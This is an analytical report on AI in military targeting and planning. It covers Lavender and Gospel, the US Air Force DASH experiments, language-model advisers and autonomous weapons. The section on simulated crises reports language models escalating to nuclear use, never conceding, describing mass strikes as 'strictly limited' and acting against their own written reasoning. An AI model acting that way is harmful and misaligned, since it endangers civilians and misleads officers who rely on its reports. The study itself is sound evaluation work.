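Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds 4,000 fighters and 11,760 civilians. About three quarters of the people added are civilians, even though fighters still make up just over half of the whole list. A list's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy for the people near the bottom.

Statistics alone cannot settle where the cut-off should be, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let B be the value that commanders put on striking a fighter and C the harm they attach to striking a civilian in error. Leaving bystanders aside, a strike on someone with probability p of being a fighter is worthwhile, on this reckoning, only if:

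p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

A commander who considers targeting a non-fighter nine times as bad as letting a fighter go needs a probability above 90% that a person is a fighter before targeting them. If the commander considers the two errors equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. Whoever sets the cut-off makes this moral and military judgement, even if they never write down how they weigh the two errors.

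In a recorded lecture in 2023, the data-science chief said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. By his account, Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the setting, so it can't be used as a count of fighters.

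### Who counts as a member

Changing the cut-off score does not correct bad labels in the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's data-science team told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on such examples treats a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and gives high scores to other people with similar jobs. Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about the West Bank, where Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups. If the training labels used a definition that broad, the model's scores would reflect it.

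Loose labels can also hide a system's errors when it is tested. About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correctly affiliated with Hamas, according to +972's sources. If that 90% included police or rescue workers who made up 15 of every 100 people selected, only 75% of the list would belong to the armed wing. The loose label matters more than the sample size, since even 300 checks would give a margin of error of only about three percentage points.

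Software can also make mistakes when it links a phone to its user. B. said that most of Lavender's errors happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Even if the score was right for the previous owner, the bomb could then fall on the person now carrying the phone.

### The evidence on Lavender

Nearly everything public about Lavender's wartime use comes from anonymous insiders. +972 and its partner Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, while the Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems and obtained documents. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in 2024 by the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems. The army responded to the allegations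 in a statement to the Guardian.

In this table, "documented" means an official statement or recording exists, "alleged" means the claim rests on anonymous testimony, and "disputed" means the army or another source contradicts it.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 used a tool in 2021 that scored people by their likeness to known militants | Recorded lecture by the unit's data-science chief | Documented, but its identity with Lavender is an inference |
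| Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | Sources of +972 Magazine; The Washington Post also describes a score | Disputed: the IDF denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| It marked as many as 37,000 people for possible attack | Four of +972's sources | Disputed: the army denies that a kill list exists |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | +972's sources, citing the hand-checked sample | Alleged |
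| Review took about 20 seconds a person | One officer, describing his own work | Disputed |
| The army cut the required human-derived corroboration from two pieces to one | Two people who spoke to the Post | Alleged |
| Some soldiers attacked with no corroboration | One soldier who spoke to the Post | Disputed: the army says that analysts must verify every target |
| Commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two of +972's sources; testimonies collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence give about 15 | Disputed: the army says that it assesses each strike individually |

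In its reply, the army calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. This conflicts less with the officers' testimonies than it seems to, because the army was describing what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The army's denial that any AI system tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist is harder to accept, because an officer from Unit 8200 had presented a tool "for finding new terrorists".

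*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. It cites the Post's investigation, which found that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. But the same investigation reports that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This evidence supports the paper's point about commanders better than its doubt about hasty checks, and practice may well have differed between units and from week to week.

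The insiders also disagree about timing. One told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. Others said that the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and added everyone on them to its tracking software some weeks later. Because the dates are so uncertain, nobody can tell from the published accounts how many deaths resulted from Lavender's output.

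The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. If Lavender was right about 90% of the 37,000 people it marked, it identified 33,300 militants, more than the roughly 30,000 Hamas members Israel thought were in Gaza. Some of them might have belonged to Islamic Jihad, but Lavender would still have had to identify a large majority of all militants, including the junior ones Israel had not tracked. More probably, the 90% figure came from a stricter setting, or the army was counting some people who weren't fighters.

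### Gospel and the status of buildings

Gospel combines the output of hundreds of algorithms, according to The Washington Post. An analyst vets its recommendations, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. Recognising the fabric is object detection like Maven's, but concluding that a rocket lies underneath is an inference. A former officer said that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

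Aviv Kochavi, a former army chief of staff who had championed the technology, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, 730 times the old rate. The army announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. These figures do not show how many of the targets had a military use.

Some buildings became targets more because of human policy than because of data. +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *'A mass assassination factory'*, describes "power targets", high-rises and public buildings that, according to its sources, the army bombed partly to put pressure on civilians. One former participant said that officers had asked his team to look for towers with half a floor that they could attribute to Hamas. Software might help to find the half floor, but people decided that it justified destroying the tower. By the army's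 count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets, though it said that all its strikes had a legitimate military target.

A bomb on a family home will hit a fighter only if several inferences are right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a man is a fighter, a 90% chance that the records link him to the right house and an 80% chance that he is inside. If these are independent, the bomb has only a 65% chance of hitting a fighter. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel has a tool, known as "Where's Daddy?", that alerts operators when a marked person enters a place. The organization warns that phone location is too imprecise for this purpose.

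A building's use can also change after someone has recorded it. During the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) attributes the strike to apparently faulty historical data. The institute calls this a human error, though it considers AI tools almost certain to have had some part in preparing the strike. More accurate software would not have helped if it used the same old record.

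### What commanders decided

If the testimonies are accurate, Lavender ranked people and other software linked them to phones and houses. Commanders decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target regardless of rank, whereas in earlier wars the targets had been a few dozen senior figures. They also decided where to set the cut-off in the ranking, how much corroboration to require, to attack people at home, and how many bystander deaths to accept. +972 Magazine reports that for junior operatives they preferred unguided bombs, which were cheaper and could bring down a whole house.

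The limit on bystander deaths could matter far more than Lavender's 10% error rate, which some critics concentrate on. At that error rate, 100 strikes would target ten people who are not militants. A limit of 15 civilians per strike would permit up to 1,500 further deaths, even if every target were a militant. Actual deaths may have been well below that ceiling, and +972's sources said that the limit varied, at one point dropping to five.

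Software also estimated how many civilians a strike would put at risk. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated a building's occupancy by comparing the number of phones connected to a nearby mast with the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the building could go to a commander for a decision. This method underestimates the number of civilians because it misses people without a working phone, such as children who don't have one or adults whose batteries are flat. For example, if 2,000 phones were connected in a district of 10,000 people, a building with 40 residents would show 20% occupancy, or eight people. If half the people still there had no working phone, the true figure would be 40%, or 16 people.

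Officers told +972 that the army turned to automated software because it had expanded the list to tens of thousands of people. A commander could have adopted the same policy without Lavender, but analysts investigating each person by hand could not have carried it out as quickly.

### Whether a score can satisfy the law

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Human Rights Watch argues that suspicion scores reverse this presumption. The software starts with surveillance of a whole population and marks people as military targets using criteria that an algorithm developed, such as their contacts, which may be innocent.

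The IDF replies that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and that its analysts must independently verify whether each person meets the legal definition. On this view the score is one piece of evidence, like an informant's tip. The law doesn't forbid circumstantial evidence, and an analyst who works from intercepts by hand is also estimating a probability. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His worry about human judgement is reasonable, but we can't tell from a 10% error rate whether the machine was better without also knowing the error rate of analysts doing the same job.

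Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty required for an attack as a single threshold. A numerical cut-off makes it easy to do the same in practice. But a figure of 90% accuracy describes a target list as a whole, and the strength of the evidence varies from person to person. There may be three strong indications against one person, while another barely passed the cut-off because he inherited a phone. An officer who knows only that both are on the list cannot tell that the second case is doubtful.

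Access to the underlying evidence could partly solve this problem. Human Rights Watch says the algorithm's criteria are technically impossible to scrutinise, but according to the Post, an analyst could view the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders were less able to check a finding, because their reports did not show whether it came from an algorithm or from human sources.

A broader defence comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of those weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, which forbids making civilians the object of attack and forbids indiscriminate attacks. On this reading, not every honest mistake is a violation. The defence fits scoring systems less well, because a civilian whom the software wrongly lists becomes the intended target, and the army reportedly knew in advance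 roughly how often it would make this mistake.

The law also obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is the strongest objection to relying on a score alone. A score can give an analyst good reason to investigate someone, but it can't replace a further check that the army has time to make, such as finding out who now carries the phone. An officer who defended Lavender told +972 Magazine that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". That may be true when a launcher is about to fire, but when the target was a junior member asleep at home, time was short largely because the army had decided to attack so many people like him at once.

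## Drafting plans and advising commanders

Once a staff is confident in a target, it has to decide which weapon to use, which aircraft should carry it, what support that aircraft needs and whether the target is worth the risk. Staff officers write up the answer as a course of action, an option that states which forces do what, when and by which route. Two kinds of software now help with this. Optimisation programs search possible plans for the one that scores best on a formula, so a person first has to put numbers on what matters. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, give advice in ordinary prose without needing those numbers, which makes them easier to use but makes their priorities much harder to inspect.

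### Matching weapons to targets

The basic version of the planner's puzzle is the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target i has a value Vᵢ, a number for how bad it would be if the target survived, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys it. A target survives only if every weapon assigned to it fails. If those failures are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of failure. The program looks for the assignment with the smallest total:

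expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The product covers only the weapons assigned to target i, and each weapon can go to only one target.

Suppose two missiles are approaching. The first is heading for an air base, which the commander values at 10, and the second for a fuel depot, valued at 6. Interceptor A would stop the first missile with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. Interceptor B is worse against both, at 0.5 and 0.3. These figures are invented. There are four ways to assign the two interceptors to the missiles.

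| Plan | Expected loss if the depot is worth 6 | Expected loss if the depot is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A at the first missile, B at the second | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.7 = **6.2** | 10 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 8.3 |
| B at the first missile, A at the second | 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 = 6.8 | 10 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.3 = **7.7** |
| Both at the first | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 6 = 7.0 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 9 = 10.0 |
| Both at the second | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 11.3 | 10 + 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 11.9 |

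If the commander values the fuel depot at 6, the better interceptor should go to the missile that threatens the base. If the commander raises that value to 9, perhaps because the other depots have burned down, the better interceptor should go to the missile that threatens the depot instead. The commander's judgment changes the best plan even though the missiles and interceptors are the same.

The reversal happens because A's advantage over B is 0.3 against the first missile and 0.4 against the second. Moving A to the second missile therefore raises the expected loss at the base by 0.3 × 10 = 3 and lowers the expected loss at the depot by 0.4 times the depot's value, so the two plans are equally good when the depot is worth 7.5. When the depot is worth 9, the base is still more valuable, yet it gets the worse interceptor. A common rule of thumb is to make the single most useful shot first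 and then do the best with what is left. Under that rule, A protects the base, because that shot removes 8 points of expected loss, but the total expected loss is then 8.3 instead of 7.7.

The software becomes more useful as the problem grows. Ten interceptors can be assigned to ten missiles in ten billion ways. No known method solves every large case quickly, and programs for large cases often produce a plan that is good but not provably the best.

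The choice of formula is also a judgement. Minimising expected loss gives the best average result. A commander who cares only about stopping both missiles would send A to the second one even when the depot is worth 6, because that plan stops both 35% of the time, against 24% for the plan with the lowest expected loss. The formula also assigns no value to holding an interceptor back, so the plan it produces always fires everything. More complex versions cover several waves, but someone then has to estimate what the enemy will send next.

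The probabilities depend less on opinion than the values do, but they can also be wrong. If cloud cuts A's chance against the second missile from 0.7 to 0.5, the original plan is best again, even with the depot at 9. A program that still uses 0.7 will recommend the swap, and the true expected loss will be 9.5 instead of 8.3.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been testing software for this sort of work in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second round, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and a group of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write tools for "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes programmers sitting beside battle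 managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, and revising the tools as the managers commented on them.

In Air Force experiments, staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Breaking Defense calculates that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast. His figure may be lower because it includes the time people spent reading and choosing, though he did not say so, while the 400-fold figure covers only computing time.

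Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example from a general on the project, in which a plan relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. This is the same kind of error as the out-of-date 0.7 above, because the plan is coherent and only someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast will see the problem. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and said a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

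The Air Force's account is more positive. In the official release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The release and the general may both be right, because software that errs as often as a hurried crew can still produce many bad plans.

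Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options during a fight. In practice a battle manager works from the top of a ranked list, so the ranking rule matters far more than the number of options. At 70% validity, 90 of the 300 would be flawed, which hardly matters unless one is ranked first. Ohlund said that the tools ranked their output by the commander's intent. Someone must first put that intent into a form the program can compute, much as the commander above had to give the depot a number.

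A list can also be useful because it includes options the crew would not have thought of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting anyone at risk.

Officers have long worried that planning software would have the opposite effect and make plans formulaic. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an earlier Army test of this at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. One team of eight majors and lieutenant colonels planned by hand, and another team of eight did the same tasks with decision aids that included a planning program called CADET. The experimenters found no evidence that the aids encouraged formulaic planning, and thought they might even encourage unconventional plans by letting officers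 explore more options. With only one team on each side, though, the test could have detected only a very large effect, and any difference might have come from the officers.

### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

The most quoted result comes from the third round, in September 2025, when American, Canadian and British operators and the software all had to produce complete courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best software. The release gives the software's time both as less than a minute and as "up to 90% faster", which would be about two minutes, so the speed is only approximate.

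The release does not define "valid" or say who evaluated the plans, how many they evaluated, or whether they knew which ones came from software. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the Air Force, which ran the programme, also evaluated the plans. The most natural reading is that a valid plan could work as written, with enough fuel, a weapon that suits the target and timings that fit together. The cloudy-weather plan would not be valid under this reading.

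If that reading is right, validity is only a minimum requirement, and valid plans can differ greatly in quality. All four ways of firing the two interceptors are valid, but the worst has nearly twice the expected loss of the best. A valid plan can also use a scarce missile on a trivial target, or send a tanker aircraft into danger to gain five minutes.

The comparison is also between the best software and people in general, and the top score in a group tends to overstate how good the tool is. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time and judges marked 30 plans from each, the top tool would typically score about 93% by luck alone. Luck of that size would explain only a small part of a gap of 49 percentage points, but without the other tools' scores, nobody can say how well a typical supplier's software would work for an air force.

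Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, with one hour to solve them under constant pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat each target. The crews forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97% score had cleaned up the data beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form its program could use, so the score reflects a good deal of human preparation.

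The test is still useful, because real crews in a large war would also face unfamiliar problems, too many documents and too little time, and a program that stores every number in the briefing would help them. The result supports the claim that software can help inexperienced crews with well-described problems. It doesn't show that software plans better than an experienced joint staff working with its own systems and data, because nobody tested that. Weather played a part only when human organisers announced its effects, such as a closed airfield, even though the software had mishandled weather in the previous round. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as about 80% solutions and a good starting point.

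### Why the rounds cannot be compared

Each round tested a different task, so the software's figures of 70% in July and 97% in September don't show a trend. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley's release about a later experiment called MASH, describes the three functions. The first recommends what actions can be taken against a target, the second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third adds whatever else the chosen weapon needs throughout the operation, such as refuelling or jamming. Early coverage of the first round in Breaking Defense reported decisions seven times as fast and three times as many "valid" solutions. The second figure is based on a count, so it can't be compared with a percentage.

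| Round | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Recommending actions against a target | Decisions seven times as fast | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choosing a weapon | People: 3 options in about 16 minutes. Software: 10 in about 8 seconds | Software about as accurate as people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Building a complete course of action | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
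| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One crew did five or six tasks in the time of one | Analysis still under way when officials described it |

MASH was closer to real staff work because it linked tools from different companies, so one program's output became the next one's input. Linking tools also compounds their errors, as in the chain of inferences behind a strike on a family home. And a second tool can't rank an action that the first one never listed. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the early trends resembled the previous results, and he mentioned speed and the number of viable options. The figure of five or six tasks comes from one captain's description of his own crew.

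Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps needed to produce a plan that forces can execute, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The most recent round, which the Air Force described in September 2026, seems to have moved towards harder questions. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or validity, but quotes Ohlund saying that future experiments will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The word "valid" is least useful for such problems, because two competent officers can disagree about whether the same plan is worth the risk, and data on missile performance will not resolve their disagreement.

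### Language models on a staff

A language model is a neural network that engineers train on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They then train it further on human ratings to make its replies more useful. It writes a reply one piece at a time, based on the request and what it has already written. The assignment formula keeps every value in a table where an officer can change it, but this procedure has no such table.

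An officer using a language model, in the Maven Smart System or elsewhere, can check its output more easily for some tasks than for others. Suppose the officer asks which launchers within 50 km of a bridge have moved since noon. The model translates the question into a database query, and ordinary software runs it. If the model translates "moved" as "first seen", the answer will look plausible but be wrong. Anyone who can read the query can find the mistake.

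Summaries are harder to check. If a model condenses 200 overnight reports into one page, an officer can compare each sentence with the report it came from, but would have to read all 200 to notice a report that the model left out. Filtering radar contacts creates the same problem, while highlighting them leaves every contact visible.

When a model proposes options, there may be no source document to check them against. A paragraph that recommends striking a bridge tonight presents facts about the bridge, guesses about the enemy and a judgment about acceptable risk in the same tone. Staff who stop writing such paragraphs may also get worse at judging them.

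Developers have made some progress with the factual part. Models sometimes make baseless statements, which engineers call hallucinations. According to Breaking Defense, a well-established remedy is to make the model base its output on a defined set of data that people have verified. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in the third DASH round, though he warned that language models may not be trained on military jargon and acronyms. But verified data can't supply priorities. A model with a perfect record of every depot and air base still has to weigh one against the other, and the commander can't look up how much weight it gives each. An officer can write in the request that the depot matters nearly as much as the base, but can't know whether the model rates the depot at 9 or 7 when the base is 10.

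### Simulated crises

Nobody can read a model's priorities directly, so researchers try to infer them from how models act in invented crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two influential studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Both studies used models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones, but their method is less dated.

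Payne, of King's College London, ran a larger experiment with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed power in a fictional crisis. Every pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's move until both had committed.

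The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a number for analysis, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. He also had the game occasionally replace a chosen action with a more violent one, by accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was unintended.

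| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes or went further | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so 14% is two cases and 7% is one. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the accident rule produced the final step to all-out war. The model had chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one and an "expanded nuclear campaign" in the other. Those choices are extreme, but Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, so ranking the models on this point from the table alone would put them in the wrong order.

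The results in the first column are harder to explain away. All three models used nuclear weapons in most of their games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions (alerts and above). No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of moves.

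Payne suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may be a third cause. The scenarios cast the models as rising or declining powers, and one included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so when Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly following the prompt. Behavior in an assigned role reveals little about a model's own dispositions. But a military staff would also give a model a role and a scenario, so it would be useful to know how readily the model escalates to nuclear war when following them.

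Deadlines made a large difference. Without one, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In scenarios with a fixed last turn, it won six of eight, and its median peak on the ladder rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900. With only 12 games, a difference in wins at least this lopsided would turn up by luck about one time in 16 even if deadlines had no effect on its chances. The jump in escalation makes luck less likely, but Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

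This may be the study's most practical finding for a commander. A model that a staff judged cautious in unhurried exercises could give very different advice when someone types that a decision is due by midnight. Asking the same question with and without the deadline would expose the difference in a few seconds.

The models' forecasts failed at similar moments, when an opponent changed its behaviour. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of the opponent's next action were off by an average of only 85 points on the ladder. But in a crisis limited to 12 turns, Claude was far ahead on turn 11, took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 jumped to a threat of strategic strikes. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast that no strike would come. Human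 intelligence services have made the same mistake. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an adviser will be right when the opponent changes its behaviour.

GPT-5.2 also showed that the language of legal and moral limits can accompany almost any action. On the last turn of one game, it chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". That phrase would look reassuring in a staff paper. Payne notes that the model's reasoning included this kind of ethical concern in both its passive and its ruthless games, so a reader could not have predicted from the wording alone which behavior to expect.

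### From a game to a headquarters

Payne's models played heads of state with full authority. A model on a staff would make suggestions to officers, who can ignore them and will usually know more about the situation than they typed into the request. The 86% in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often a real headquarters with such an adviser would use nuclear weapons. The officers might reject every aggressive option. They might also tend to choose from the middle of the list they receive, which would still mean a violent option if every option were violent. A game between two programs can't show which would happen.

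Payne's tournament also had no human players, so it can't show whether the models were more warlike than humans would have been under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with human players, so their finding that the models were more aggressive is more informative, even though it concerns older models. But people in wargames know that the consequences aren't real, and may take risks that they would refuse in office.

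The explanations that models write need similar caution. Payne's tournament produced about 780,000 words of them, and he treats them as evidence of how the models reason. They record what the models wrote before acting, but a model can write a sensible analysis and then do something that doesn't follow from it. Claude, for example, admitted that it might be underestimating the risk of escalation and made a huge escalation on the same turn. Persuasive written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence about a recommendation than it may seem to an officer reading it.

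Simulations are better suited to finding a model's weaknesses before a headquarters uses it. They are easy to repeat hundreds of times with a different deadline, role or version of the model. If the model's behaviour changes sharply between two versions of the same crisis, that is a warning whatever the true rate of escalation. The simulations need repeating after each update because a new version can behave differently.

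Researchers would have to study staffs directly to learn how a model affects their decisions. The Army's test at Fort Leavenworth had roughly the right design, since officers did the same tasks with and without the software, but researchers would need to randomly assign many teams to each condition and use judges who do not know which plans had machine help. They should also include some deliberately wrong advice to measure how often staffs catch it. In the DASH experiments, the flawed plans were accidental, and the published results do not include how many the battle managers caught.

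## Letting a machine make the final decision to fire

After someone switches on an autonomous weapon, a match between its sensor data and a stored description is enough to start an attack, and nobody approves that particular shot. There is no review stage like the one in which a commander can reject a bad plan or an analyst can delete a false detection. People still make choices that lead up to the attack, but they leave much more undecided with some weapons than with others.

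### What people settle beforehand

The stored description is the target profile. As Outlook India summarises the Red Cross's account, sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares them with the profile. The whole sequence runs like this:

1. A person sets the area, the length of the search and the target profile, then activates the weapon.
2. The sensor measures whatever comes within range, and software compares each object with the profile.
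3. If an object matches closely enough, the weapon fires at it or dives on it.
4. If nothing matches in time, the weapon does whatever its designers chose for that case, such as destroying itself.

By step 1, people have decided that attacking this kind of object in this area is justified. They have also chosen the warhead and how close a match must be. The match then determines which object the weapon hits, where and when, and therefore who is nearby. A commander can estimate the danger to civilians across the whole area but can't check the spot where the warhead will go off.

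This is why area and duration matter so much. The expected number of wrong matches is:

wrong matches = harmless objects passing per hour × hours of search × share that the software mistakes for targets

Suppose three civilian trucks an hour pass through the area and the software mistakes one in 20 for a military truck. If no real target turns up first, a ten-minute search has about a one in 40 chance of ending in an attack on a civilian truck. A two-hour search with the same software and profile has about a one in four chance.

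Target profiles also differ in how well they separate military objects from civilian ones. The Ukrainian firm ZIR System sells a module that detects targets for strike drones. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the module's software can identify infantry, artillery, tanks and trucks, but also civilian cars and minivans. Somebody has to choose which of these classes the drone may attack, and a vehicle's class does not show who is inside or whose side they are on.

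The table compares the main families of weapon. The third family has two rows because jamming changes who makes the final decision to fire if it cuts the radio link before the pilot has picked a target.

| Weapon | What the profile describes | Does a person know the specific target? | Can a person still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive system in automatic mode | Speed and course of an incoming object | Not in advance, though an operator may see it on a screen | Yes, for a few seconds |
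| Loitering weapon that searches an area | A radar signal, or the look of a class of object | No, only the class and the area | Only if it has a working link |
| Automated final approach, pilot has picked the target | The look of one particular object | Yes | Only while the link lasts |
| Automated final approach, link lost before the pilot picks | The look of a class of object | No | No |

### Defence against missiles and shells

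Navies have let machines make the decision to fire for decades. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that entered service in 1980, can search, track and fire by itself in its automatic mode. It identifies targets mainly by their movement, looking for anything approaching fast on a course that threatens the ship. Israel's Trophy does a similar job on tanks. Its radar detects an incoming rocket, its computer calculates whether the rocket will hit, and if so a launcher fires a burst of metal fragments at it. The crew decides when to switch either system on, but has very little time to check each shot.

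The American Patriot also has an automatic mode, but its missiles can shoot down aircraft as well as other missiles, so a mistake can kill a crew. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot software classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers operating the battery made the final decision to fire, and both airmen died. In automatic mode, the same classification could have launched the missile without the soldiers' decision.

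Ukraine keeps a person in the loop even when the target is a drone with no one on board. Its defence ministry says that the operator of its new interceptors selects an incoming Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and orders the engagement, and the interceptor then carries it out, according to Outlook India. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. People are involved at that step because Ukrainian rules require it. Kokhanovskyy said he would very much like to run such systems with full autonomy, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

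### The last kilometre of a drone's flight

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine using live video from the drone's camera. CSIS reports that the video can arrive two or three seconds late. In that time, a truck doing 50 km/h moves about 30 to 40 metres. Portable jammers with a range of 200 or 300 metres also protect valuable targets, so the pilot tends to lose control just before impact.

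Automated final approach avoids both problems. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used such systems, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. The onboard computer then follows the selected point and steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course towards, say, a thinner part of a tank's armour. A rival module from a firm called The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100 and uses one algorithm to track the target and another to fly the drone. CSIS puts the usual lock-on distance in combat at about a kilometre, well outside a portable jammer's range.

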